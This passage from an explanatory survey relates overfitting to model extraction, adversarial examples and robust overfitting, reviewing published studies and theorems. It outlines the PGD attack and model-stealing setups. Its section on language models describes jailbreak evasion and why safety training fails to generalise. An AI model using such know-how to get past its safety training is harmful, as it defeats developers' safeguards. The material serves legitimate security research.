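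Oliynyk and colleagues go further and say that the target's accuracy limits how often a copy can agree with it. That holds roughly in their experiments, but it isn't a general rule. One of their copies agreed with the least accurate target on 91.95% of images, slightly above that target's accuracy of 91.76%. For the undefended SimpleCNN targets in the main experiment, agreement exceeded accuracy by much more. On STL10, the target was 51.6% accurate, but the copy agreed with it on 66.3% of images. Even if the copy matched every correct answer, it must also have reproduced at least 30% of the target's mistakes.

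The trend also reverses in the last column, where the most accurate target was the hardest to match. The reversal is sharper for copies that start from random parameters rather than from a network already trained on other images. After 45,000 artificial images, such copies agreed with the two less accurate targets on about 68% of test images and with the most accurate one on only 51%. That target had been trained in two stages, starting with a different image collection, so accuracy may not be the whole cause. The study also covers just three targets and doesn't report their training accuracies, so it can't isolate the effect of the gap.

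A much larger study, *SecurityNet* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), found the opposite trend in attacks on 389 image classifiers that other people had trained and published. Within each dataset, more accurate targets produced less accurate copies, with correlations from −0.603 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, to −0.873 on CIFAR-100. For most ImageNet targets with more than 75% accuracy, the copies were no more than 40% accurate.

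Comparing models within a dataset avoids the main weakness of the four-dataset correlation. But Zhang and colleagues compared extraction with the targets' accuracy, not with their gaps, and mostly reported the copies' accuracy. Accuracy and agreement had a correlation of 0.991 across all 389 targets, but that figure combines five datasets of very different difficulty, so the two measures may be less closely correlated within a single dataset.

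The strength of the attack may explain why the two studies disagree. In their main tests, Zhang and colleagues used the same modest type of network for every copy and trained it for only 30 epochs. A larger network produced worse copies on the three datasets where they tried it. On ImageNet, their copies averaged 36.3% accuracy after querying half the target's training images, whereas Jagielski and colleagues had reached 64.5% on a different target with about 130,000 images, roughly a tenth of that training set. When an attack is strong enough to reproduce nearly all the target's correct answers, mostly the mistakes remain to be copied, and an accurate target makes fewer of them. A weaker attack may also fail to reproduce correct answers, especially when the target is a large network with complicated behaviour, as the most accurate published models often are. This is only a guess, but it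 would also fit the reversal with artificial images, where the attacker's data was poor.

Zhang and colleagues found that one group of models behaved differently: CIFAR-10 classifiers from security research, mostly on adversarial examples, that performed badly at their ordinary task. In this group, target accuracy and copy accuracy had a correlation of 0.998. Such a high correlation is unsurprising, because many of the copies agreed closely with their targets, and a copy that nearly always gives its target's answer will have nearly the same accuracy. The correlation is therefore of little use in judging which of these targets was easiest to match.

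Zhang and colleagues also noticed that the target models in an earlier study, apparently the one by Liu and colleagues, had perfect training accuracy. The gap between training and test accuracy therefore depended only on test accuracy, so the negative correlation between the gap and extraction is the same result as a positive correlation between test accuracy and extraction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks can behave differently on poorly trained targets, and advise researchers to test well-trained ones.

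### Hard to match, or worth having?

Even if overfitting does lower agreement, it may not protect the developer's business, because a copy can disagree with its target and still be good enough to sell as a rival service. One copy made by Oliynyk and colleagues agreed with its target on 93.5% of test images but was 96.7% accurate, while the target was 93.6% accurate. The copy started from a network already trained on a large image collection, which presumably helped it avoid many of the target's mistakes.

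A copy can also be more accurate than an overfitted target because it leaves out noise that the target has memorised. The single-threshold copy of Model A in the previous section is an example.

An attacker can check agreement more easily than accuracy. As *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* points out, measuring agreement takes only the target's answers, whereas measuring accuracy takes correct labels. A high score can still hide differences that matter. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, copied models that predict people's income, employment and whether they have moved house. They then made thousands of variants of each copy by randomly switching off a small share of its units, and compared their predictions using two measures:

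- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of people for whom any single variant disagrees with the original copy.
- **Ambiguity** is the share of people for whom at least one variant disagrees with it.

When few units were switched off in the income model, discrepancy was 8% to 10% and ambiguity was 20% to 74%. Measures of fairness between Black and white people also differed between variants. Two attackers could therefore extract models that have similar agreement scores but treat particular people differently.

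Ambiguity rises with the number of variants, so a high value is less alarming than it sounds. If 5,000 variants each disagreed with the copy about a random 0.1% of people, more than 99% of people would get a different answer from at least one variant. For the model that predicted who had moved house, ambiguity reached 100% while discrepancy stayed close to zero. Discrepancy is more relevant to someone who steals one model and uses it. Baltz and colleagues didn't compare targets that overfit by different amounts, so their results don't show whether overfitting makes these hidden differences larger.

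### An experiment that would separate the causes

*SoK* proposes that overfitting and memorisation explain why a defence against one attack often changes a model's exposure to others. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, a software library for testing such side effects, say that a comprehensive evaluation of the factors behind overfitting and memorisation is still missing. For model extraction, a useful start would be to vary the gap and the test accuracy separately on the same dataset, for example by training targets with these training accuracies:

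| | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy 70% | 72% | 90% |
| Test accuracy 80% | 82% | 100% |

All the targets would have the same architecture, and each cell would need many of them because results vary between training runs. The developer could get a small gap by using plenty of training images and stopping early, and a large gap at the same test accuracy by using fewer images and training for longer. Since this changes the amount of data as well as the gap, the experiment should also widen the gap in another way, such as by flipping some training labels. If both methods have the same effect on copying, the gap is more likely to be the cause.

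The attacker would use the same fresh images, number of queries and type of copy against every target. Running each attack once with probabilities and once with labels only would show how much of any effect comes from overconfident answers. The researchers should report the copy's accuracy and its agreement with the target, with agreement split between the target's correct answers and its mistakes.

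The researchers would also need a baseline, because two good classifiers agree on most images even if neither is a copy, since both are usually right. They could get one by training a model on the attacker's images with the correct labels instead of the target's answers. If this model agreed with the target on 78% of test images and the copy agreed on 80%, the attacker would have learned very little about the target's peculiarities from the queries.

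Finally, they would repeat the whole grid on several datasets of equal size. If agreement falls from left to right in every grid, overfitting makes models harder to match. If agreement changes only from top to bottom, the four-dataset result was due to accuracy. If it differs between grids but not within them, the result was due to the data. The library by Waheed and colleagues already has most of the software needed, including a model extraction attack, LiRA for membership inference and DP-SGD.

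## Does overfitting make a model easier to fool?

A classifier that has memorised wrong labels is easier to fool, because an attacker can often push an input towards one of its memorised mistakes. But overfitting is probably not the main cause of adversarial examples. Image classifiers with high accuracy on new data are also easy to fool, and some of the patterns that attackers exploit also make these classifiers accurate.

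### Distance to the nearest mistake

Model A, the nearest-neighbour classifier from the first section, stores 1,000 training points, about 100 of which have flipped labels. An input is on average about 0.005 from the nearest flipped point. Model B changes its answer only at its threshold of 0.5, which is on average 0.25 from an input.

Suppose an attacker can move an input by up to 0.01 and succeeds if the model's answer differs from the true, noise-free label. The attacker can fool A on about 87% of inputs, because that many have a training point with a flipped label within 0.01. The attacker can fool B on only the 2% of inputs that lie within 0.01 of the threshold.

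*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into ordinary error and boundary error. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that an attacker can push across a decision boundary. Model A gets about 10% of inputs wrong without any attack, so the other 77 points of its robust error are boundary error. The generalisation gap doesn't include boundary error.

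The gap can therefore shrink while the model stays just as easy to fool. Suppose A has 10,000 training points and only 1% of the labels are wrong. Its accuracy on new data with equally noisy labels rises to 98%, and its gap falls from 18 points to 2. But there are still about 100 flipped points, so the nearest one remains about 0.005 away and the attack works about as often as before. In this example, vulnerability depends on the number of memorised mistakes rather than their share of the data.

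### Fitting noisy labels exactly

A model can sometimes fit noisy training data perfectly and still do well on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) analyse methods that do this by blending the labels of nearby training points instead of copying the nearest one. If a training point has the wrong label and its neighbours all have the right one, a nearest-neighbour rule in 20 dimensions gives the wrong answer in about 1/20 of the region between these points. Blending gives it in only 1/2^20 of the region, or about a millionth. The mislabelled point then adds almost nothing to the test error, but the model still gives wrong answers in a tiny region around it.

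Their Theorem 5.1 shows that, for any distance, however small, these pockets will almost certainly leave a wrong answer within that distance of every possible input once the training set is large enough. The theorem applies to classifiers that fit every training label and whose answers approach those of the best possible classifier as the training set grows. It also assumes that every input has some chance of carrying a wrong label.

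To prove this, Belkin and colleagues cover the input space with a finite number of small balls. With enough data, every ball contains a training point with a wrong label. The classifier fits that label, so every input in the ball is close to a point that the classifier gets wrong.

Meanwhile, the chance of hitting a wrong answer at random falls to zero. Belkin and colleagues point out that neural networks similarly tend to withstand random noise but not a targeted search for errors.

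The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, and the number of balls grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. Dividing each side of a square into ten gives 100 cells. Dividing the range of each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit into ten gives 10^784 cells, and no training set could put a wrong label in each. Real images occupy only a tiny part of that space, so the theorem might still apply to them, depending on how tightly they cluster.

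In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) assume that much of the data falls into a limited number of balls of radius ρ, each with a single true class and a reasonable share of the data. They also assume that label noise flips each training label with probability η. If the training set is large enough for every ball to contain a flipped label, then for every input in those balls, an attacker who can move it by 2ρ can fool any model that fits all the training labels.

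Suppose that there are ten equally common balls holding all the data, and that 1% of labels are wrong. The formula for the necessary number of training examples is then

(10/0.01) × ln(10/0.05) ≈ 5,300

for a 95% chance that the result holds. That is about 53 wrong labels, enough to make every input vulnerable.

The result holds for any type of model, but it concerns changes to an input of up to 2ρ, the full width of a ball. If a ball is wide enough to contain very different photographs of cats, a change that crosses it is not subtle. For the theorem to describe a realistic attack, the balls must be small, which requires many more balls and many more wrong labels.

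*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a case in which the true rule itself resists attack. Fitting the label noise does little harm to ordinary predictions but makes the expected loss under attack grow extremely large.

### Experiments with wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues tested their idea on an artificial task built from two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They made each of the 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to the pixels of one of these images, and they flipped some of the labels.

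With very little pixel noise, the examples of each digit were almost identical, so the network couldn't memorise the wrong labels. Its training error was high, but it made few mistakes on new images, attacked or not. With more pixel noise, the network could tell the examples apart and fitted every label. Its error under attack then rose steeply with the share of wrong labels, in one setting even while the ordinary test error stayed close to zero.

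So wrong labels did little harm unless the network memorised them. Changing the pixel noise also changes the task, but two other observations support this explanation. In the network's internal representation, most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images of the opposite class. There were also far fewer adversarial examples early in training, when the network had learned the clean examples but not yet the mislabelled ones.

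Sanyal and colleagues found a similar result on the full MNIST dataset. As they randomised more of the labels, errors under attack rose much faster than ordinary test errors.

They also found wrong labels in the standard versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, so some of this happens without anyone adding noise. But they say removing wrong labels is not enough to make a model resist attack, and real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised noise alone would explain.

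Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to raise its loss, seems to discourage this kind of memorisation. When Sanyal and colleagues randomised 15% of the MNIST labels, an ordinary network fitted all of them. An adversarially trained network failed to fit 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels.

That is a modest result, because the adversarially trained network must still have fitted about 7,000 of the roughly 8,100 wrong labels. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so about 9,000 had random labels, and about one in ten of those would have been correct by chance.

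### Regularisation and steep slopes

Models can also overfit when their labels are correct. Developers usually try to reduce overfitting with regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameters. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, tested whether regularised models are also harder to fool.

Their explanation starts with the input gradient, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the input changes. If an attacker can move an input by a small distance ε, then to a first approximation

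largest increase in loss = ε × length of the input gradient

With ε = 0.1, an attacker can raise the loss by 0.05 if the gradient has length 0.5, and by 0.5 if it has length 5. Regularisation tends to make the gradient smaller because it favours smoother functions.

Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images. For each of five types of model, they compared a weakly regularised version with a strongly regularised one. For example, both neural networks had two hidden layers of 50 units, but only one was trained with a penalty on large weights. The attacker had full access to each model and could move test images by a distance of 1. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, so this was enough to turn one black pixel white or to change all 784 pixels by about 0.036 each.

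For all five types, the weakly regularised version had larger gradients and made more errors under attack. Each difference had a p-value below 0.01 over ten repetitions, which, ties aside, is only possible if the same version does worse every time. The pattern was the same for Android malware detectors, which the attacker tried to evade by adding up to 30 features to a malicious app.

This is good evidence that regularisation can help against evasion, but weaker evidence about overfitting. Demontis and colleagues chose versions with similar test accuracy and compared attack success with model complexity, not with the gap between training and test accuracy. A penalty on large weights usually narrows that gap, but it also smooths the model directly, and the smoothing might explain the whole effect.

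Large gradients are not a reliable sign of vulnerability across different types of model. The weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients of any model but was not the easiest to fool. This may be partly because doubling all the parameters of a logistic regression makes its output steeper without moving its decision boundary. Demontis and colleagues also found that nonlinear models were generally harder to fool than linear ones, so more complex models are more vulnerable only when compared with others of the same type.

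A random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, had a different problem. One of its trees classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attacker changed the answer by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Trees take their thresholds from values in the training data, so a threshold can be extremely close to a typical value. The pixel may still be a good way to tell 8s from 9s in new, unaltered images.

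### Small gaps don't prevent attacks

Overfitting is probably not the main cause of adversarial examples, because if it were, models that generalise well should be hard to fool. According to Belkin and colleagues, a small change to an image can nearly always make a neural network misclassify it.

Sanyal and colleagues give the accuracy of three versions of the ResNet-50 network on unaltered images. One had ordinary training, one had adversarial training against weaker attacks, and one had adversarial training against stronger attacks.

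| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.98% | 95.25% | 4.7 |
| Against weaker attacks | 97.23% | 92.77% | 4.5 |
| Against stronger attacks | 86.03% | 81.62% | 4.4 |

Adversarial training makes a network considerably harder to fool, but here it barely changed the gap. A reader could not tell from the last column alone which network better resists attack.

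An overfitted model's boundary can also be too simple. On artificial two-dimensional data with clean labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that ordinary neural networks learned overly simple boundaries that passed very close to many of the points. A nearest-neighbour classifier, the same type as Model A, learned a more complicated boundary that stayed farther from the points and was much harder to attack. Model A's weakness comes from its wrong training labels, not from storing every training point.

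They saw a similar effect with photographs. CIFAR-100 labels each image with a detailed category and a broader one. A network that learned the detailed categories, and then combined its scores into the broader ones, made fewer errors under attack than a network trained directly on the broader categories. Learning finer distinctions seems to have helped, although the detailed labels also gave the network more information.

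### Fragile patterns that work on new data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do help to classify new images. They define a feature as any number computed from an input x, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if, on average, it agrees with the label:

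average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

It is robust if it still does so after the attacker has made the worst allowed change δ:

average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

Some features help a model classify ordinary images, but an attacker can cancel or reverse their effect. Ordinary training does not discourage the model from using these features, because it rewards anything that predicts the label.

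To show that such features exist in real images, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. Choose a wrong target for each training image. In one version the target is random (and occasionally right by chance), while in another each class has a fixed replacement, so that every dog might become a cat.
3. Change the image very slightly, so that the classifier gives the target label. A person still sees a dog.
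4. Label the altered image with the target.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these apparently mislabelled images.
6. Test it on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

The table gives the test accuracy of the new classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on images from a subset of ImageNet classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
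| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. If the alterations had only exploited accidents in the first classifier, the second should have learned nothing useful about real images. In the version with fixed targets, a classifier that learned the visible shapes would label every test dog a cat and score close to zero. The second classifier scored 43.7%, so it must have relied on faint patterns that people don't notice and that also occur in normal photographs of cats.

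A companion experiment used training images rebuilt to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that was accurate and fairly resistant to attack. Training on images rebuilt from an ordinary network's features instead produced a network that was accurate but had almost no resistance. This suggests that vulnerability depends on the patterns in the data as well as on the training method.

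These findings seriously weaken the claim that overfitting causes evasion. A fragile pattern that works on new images raises both training and test accuracy, so it doesn't widen the gap between them. Collecting more data won't remove the pattern, because it holds beyond the training set. Such patterns also help explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples have other causes too. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that can't be used to train a new classifier to work on ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of model weights. Memorised noise is a plausible source of such bugs, so both explanations could be true of the same network.

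Another reply, by Gabriel Goh, concerns the version with random targets. The alterations might also slightly change the visible shapes, which would give the new classifier a legitimate clue. Goh found that this could account for a small part of the test accuracy. But it can't explain the accuracy in the version with fixed targets, where the visible shapes point to the wrong answer.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that the fragile patterns helped in supervised learning, where a model trains on labelled examples, but were of little use to methods that learn from images without labels. They conclude that the patterns are more like shortcuts for one style of training than real features of the objects. Even if they are right, overfitting still doesn't explain why models are easy to fool, because a shortcut that works on the test images doesn't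 widen the gap between training and test performance.

### Can accuracy itself make a model fragile?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task in which any very accurate classifier has to be easy to fool. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features that are each very slightly correlated with the label.

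Suppose a classifier averages 10,000 independent weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.04 in the direction of the label. One feature gives the right answer only about 52% of the time. But the average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean lies four standard deviations on the correct side and the classifier is almost never wrong. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.08 away from the label moves that mean to four standard deviations on the wrong side. The classifier is then almost always wrong, although each shift is tiny compared with the feature's normal variation.

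A cleverer classifier might use the strong feature too, but Tsipras and colleagues prove that this can't help much. To be 99% accurate, a classifier may be wrong on at most 1% of inputs. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, so the classifier has to overrule it on at least four-fifths of those. An attacker can reverse the weak features to make the other 95% of inputs look exactly like that 5%. The classifier will again overrule the strong feature at least four-fifths of the time, but now the strong feature is right. The classifier's accuracy under attack is therefore at most one-fifth of 95%, or 19%.

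In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier has an error rate of δ, then

accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p/(1 − p)

If the strong feature matches the correct label 95% of the time (p = 0.95), a classifier that is 96% accurate without an attack can be at most 76% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

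A model can be easy to fool without overfitting. "Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" includes a theorem about a linear classifier trained on the entire distribution rather than a sample, so it has no generalisation gap. The classifier is more than 99% accurate on ordinary inputs but less than 1% accurate under attack.

In the artificial task, no classifier can be both highly accurate and hard to fool. Sanyal and colleagues consider that unrealistic for images, since people seem to manage both. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distance between images of different classes in four datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. Apart from a handful of very noisy examples, images of different classes were at least three to seven times as far apart as the changes researchers usually allow an attacker to make. A classifier could therefore, in principle, label all of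 these images correctly and give the same answer after any change the attacker is allowed to make.

In other kinds of data, the classes are less clearly separated. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 datasets and found that five contained examples with very similar features but different labels. In the worst case, separating the classes required removing 32% of the examples.

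Even for images, the existence of a good classifier doesn't mean that ordinary training will find it. Tsipras and colleagues had already made this point, and Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but ordinary training produces a fragile one. So the reply weakens the claim that the trade-off is unavoidable, but it does much less to explain why accurate networks are so easy to fool in practice.

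Poor generalisation may still contribute to the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) shows that the trade-off can arise because a model has to generalise from limited data. It proves that robust self-training, which adds examples labelled by another model, removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise. But Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. This is the opposite of what one would expect if a shortage of data were the whole explanation.

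Memorisation is a further explanation, related to Feldman's argument that models need to memorise rare examples. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks failed to learn some unusual but correctly labelled training images and then misclassified similar test images, while an ordinary network classified both correctly. Since rare and mislabelled examples look alike during training, a method that prevents a model from memorising either kind makes it harder to fool but less accurate on rare examples.

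### Smoothness requires size

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove a more direct link between fitting noise and fragility, and this link depends on the model's size. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which a model's output can change as its input moves. If L is 1, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.1.

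Consider a model with p parameters that has trained on n examples, each with d numbers. If the model fits the training data more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, then, ignoring constants and logarithms,

L ≥ √(nd/p)

MNIST has n = 60,000 and d = 784. With 60,000 parameters, roughly the number needed to fit the labels, the bound is 28. It halves each time the number of parameters quadruples and reaches 1 at about 47 million parameters. A model therefore needs about d times as many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly as it needs to fit the data at all.

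The proof relies on a property called isoperimetry, which many high-dimensional distributions have. It means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The probability that such a function matches n random labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p functions. For at least one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², and rearranging gives the bound.

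The law applies only to models that have fitted some of the noise, so in that respect it supports the common claim that overfitting makes a model easier to fool. A developer can avoid it by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. Distilling a large model into a small one doesn't avoid it unless the large model is exponentially large.

However, the bound is a minimum for L, so it implies that a small model that fits noise can't be smooth, but not that a large one will be. It also concerns the training error and the steepest slope anywhere, whereas an attacker cares about mistakes on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke describe the relationship between these quantities as an open problem. Their main theorem is about predicting numbers instead of categories, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026), a follow-up on classifiers, emphasises how much the argument depends on isoperimetry.

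Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The comparison uses a smaller "effective" value of d because images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. With this value, the law predicts that a model needs 1 million to 10 million parameters for MNIST. The same reasoning gives 10 billion to 100 billion for ImageNet, when robustly trained ImageNet networks had 100 million to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these estimates highly speculative, since nobody knows the right value of d.

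In several experiments from 2018 to 2020, larger networks resisted attacks better than smaller ones, by more than their gain in ordinary accuracy would suggest. This is some evidence that size helps in practice, and it counts against the simple view that big models are vulnerable because they have more capacity to overfit.

### Unfamiliar data

Adversarial examples also differ from ordinary failures on unfamiliar data, which the generalisation gap does not measure either. Suppose a classifier is trained only on photographs of camels in deserts and recognises camels by the sand around them. It fails to recognise a camel in a zoo, although nobody is attacking it.

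*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) calls such clues shortcut correlations and notes that methods that discourage them often reduce accuracy on the original kind of data. Adversarial robustness involves a similar trade-off, but "robustness" here means coping with a new environment rather than an attacker. A classifier that ignores the sand and looks at the animal may do well in the zoo and still fail when someone slightly changes the image's pixels.

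Each problem needs its own test, because a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Testing on new examples from the original source reveals overfitting, testing on examples from another source reveals reliance on shortcuts that work only in the first, and searching for errors near each input reveals vulnerability to evasion.

### Evasion of language models

For a language model, evasion often means getting the model to give an answer that its developer trained it to refuse. Tests on images limit how much an attacker can change each pixel. Text has no obvious equivalent, because replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and rewriting the whole sentence can preserve it. Bubeck and Sellke's law is also hard to apply to text, because it assumes inputs that can change gradually.

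Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that "mismatched generalisation" is one reason safety training fails. A language model gains its abilities from a vast range of text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range of requests. It may therefore be able to understand and answer a kind of request that it has not learned to refuse.

The generalisation gap can't reveal this mismatch. For example, a model that refuses 99% of the harmful requests in its safety training and 99% of new requests of the same kinds has no gap. If it refuses only 40% of harmful requests of other kinds, its safety training has failed on unfamiliar data, even though the model hasn't overfitted in the usual sense.

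A larger model could be easier or harder to fool. It can handle more kinds of request, so its safety training has to cover more cases, but it may also be better at recognising that an unfamiliar request has a harmful purpose. To measure the effect of size, researchers would have to give models of different sizes the same safety training and let attackers make the same number of attempts against each. Comparing commercial models can't isolate this effect, because their developers change the safety training and the size at the same time.

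## What happens when robustness itself fails to generalise?

A network can learn to resist attacks on nearly all its training images, yet attacks can still succeed on about half of new ones. This is where overfitting affects evasion most directly, because the resistance itself fails to carry over to new images. The failure also helps attackers with membership inference, since they can treat resistance on a particular image as a sign that the network was trained on it.

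### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest total loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest total loss after an opponent has altered each example in the worst allowed way:

minimise over θ: sum over training examples of [maximum over allowed changes δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

Here f_θ is the network, x an input and y its label. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually let the opponent move each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Nobody can try every such change, so the usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), searches for a bad one:

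1. Start with a small random change to the image.
2. Calculate how the loss depends on each pixel value, and move every value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has moved further than the rules allow.
4. Repeat, often about 10 times, then train the network on the result.

The search can miss a change that would have worked, so a network's measured accuracy under attack may be higher than its true accuracy.

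In their journal version, Yeom and colleagues define the robust loss on an example as the highest loss that any allowed change can cause. Putting it into the definition of the generalisation gap gives

robust generalisation gap = expected robust loss on new data − expected robust loss on the training data

With the 0-1 loss, this is accuracy under attack on the training data minus accuracy under attack on new data.

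A model can have a small robust gap, the difference between its accuracy under attack on training and test data, and still be easy to fool. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) reports an attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that was 95% accurate on unaltered test images. Under attack, the network misclassified every training and test image, so it had no robustness that could fail to generalise, and its robust gap was zero. An adversarially trained network of the same design resisted attack on 96% of training images and 47% of test images. Its robust gap was 49 points, but it was much harder to fool.

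### Why resistance can need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had drawn attention to this gap a year earlier in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Their CIFAR-10 network also fitted its training set under attack, but its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%, then the best published result. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%. The paper calls this figure the test error but must mean accuracy, because a caption describes the result as good and Song and colleagues report 87.25% accuracy for a closely matching network. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was around 90% and the gap was small.

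Schmidt and colleagues analyse a simple task to explain how a network could have enough data for accuracy but too little for robustness. Each input is a list of d numbers, made by adding random noise to the average values for its class. The averages for one class are the negatives of those for the other.

Suppose each input is a list of 10,000 numbers, each with an average of +1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner that has seen one labelled example can classify a new input by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. If both inputs belong to the same class, the total averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it is negative less than once in 10,000 tries. A single training example therefore gives almost perfect accuracy.

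An attacker can now shift every number by 0.25, a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation, in whichever direction lowers the total. The stored example is mostly noise, and its numbers have an average size of about 4.1, so the shift lowers the total by about 10,200. This removes the margin, and the classifier is wrong slightly more than half the time. If the learner instead averages ten examples, after reversing the signs of those from the second class, much of the noise cancels. The average size falls to about 1.5, the same shift lowers the total by only about 3,800, and the classifier is almost never wrong.

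Schmidt and colleagues prove the general version for inputs made up of d numbers. When the noise is at most a certain constant times d^(1/4), one example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. Averaging reaches 99% accuracy against shifts of up to ε, where ε is neither tiny nor above 1/4, once the number of examples reaches a constant times ε²√d. No other method can do much better when the noise is at the top of this range, because any learner with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples has an expected robust error close to 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. For a fixed ε, inputs with 100 times as many numbers need roughly ten times as many examples for robust accuracy, but still only one for ordinary accuracy.

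The proof relies on the fact that a few noisy examples give the learner only a rough estimate of the class averages. If every number in that estimate is smaller than ε, the attacker can use a single shift per class to move both classes to the same place, and no learning method can tell them apart from the training data alone.

MNIST seems to avoid this problem because its pixels are nearly all black or white. When inputs contain only +1s and −1s, rounding each number to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so robustness needs no extra data. Schmidt and colleagues added a similar step to their MNIST networks, and the networks then needed far fewer images to become robust. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

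They also varied the number of training images. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than accuracy under attack did. So the need for more data isn't limited to the artificial task, although the square-root formula may not apply to photographs.

In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, no amount of data could make a classifier both highly accurate and hard to fool, whereas in this one enough data would. The CIFAR-10 network looks more like the second case, since it was accurate and robust on its training images.

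### When more training makes it worse

In ordinary deep learning, further training rarely makes a network worse on new images, so developers often train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that during adversarial training, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but after a certain point starts to fall on test images. They call this robust overfitting.

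The table compares the lowest robust test error during training with the average over the last five epochs. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255, or 4 out of 255 on ImageNet.

| Data | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the low point came just after epoch 100, when the training schedule first reduced the size of the parameter updates. Smoother schedules gave smoother curves but didn't prevent the later rise, and their best results were worse.

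The obvious remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, tracked robust error on them and kept the version of the network with the lowest error. For a fairly small network, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, close to the 46.7% they would have got by using the test set to choose the version.

Early stopping changed how several years of progress looked. TRADES, a training method from the 2019 paper that split robust error into ordinary and boundary error, had reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement. That figure depended on stopping training early, and when Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached a robust error of 42.3% on the same type of network against the same attack.

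Other standard remedies for overfitting helped less than early stopping. Without an early stop, the small network finished with a robust error of 53.0% or 55.2% under two kinds of penalty on large weights, 48.8% with a patch of each training image hidden, and 49.1% with pairs of training images blended. Larger networks showed the same late rise in robust error, but their best and final results both improved with size. The damage therefore comes from training too long, and extra capacity alone doesn't seem to cause it.

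### Hard examples

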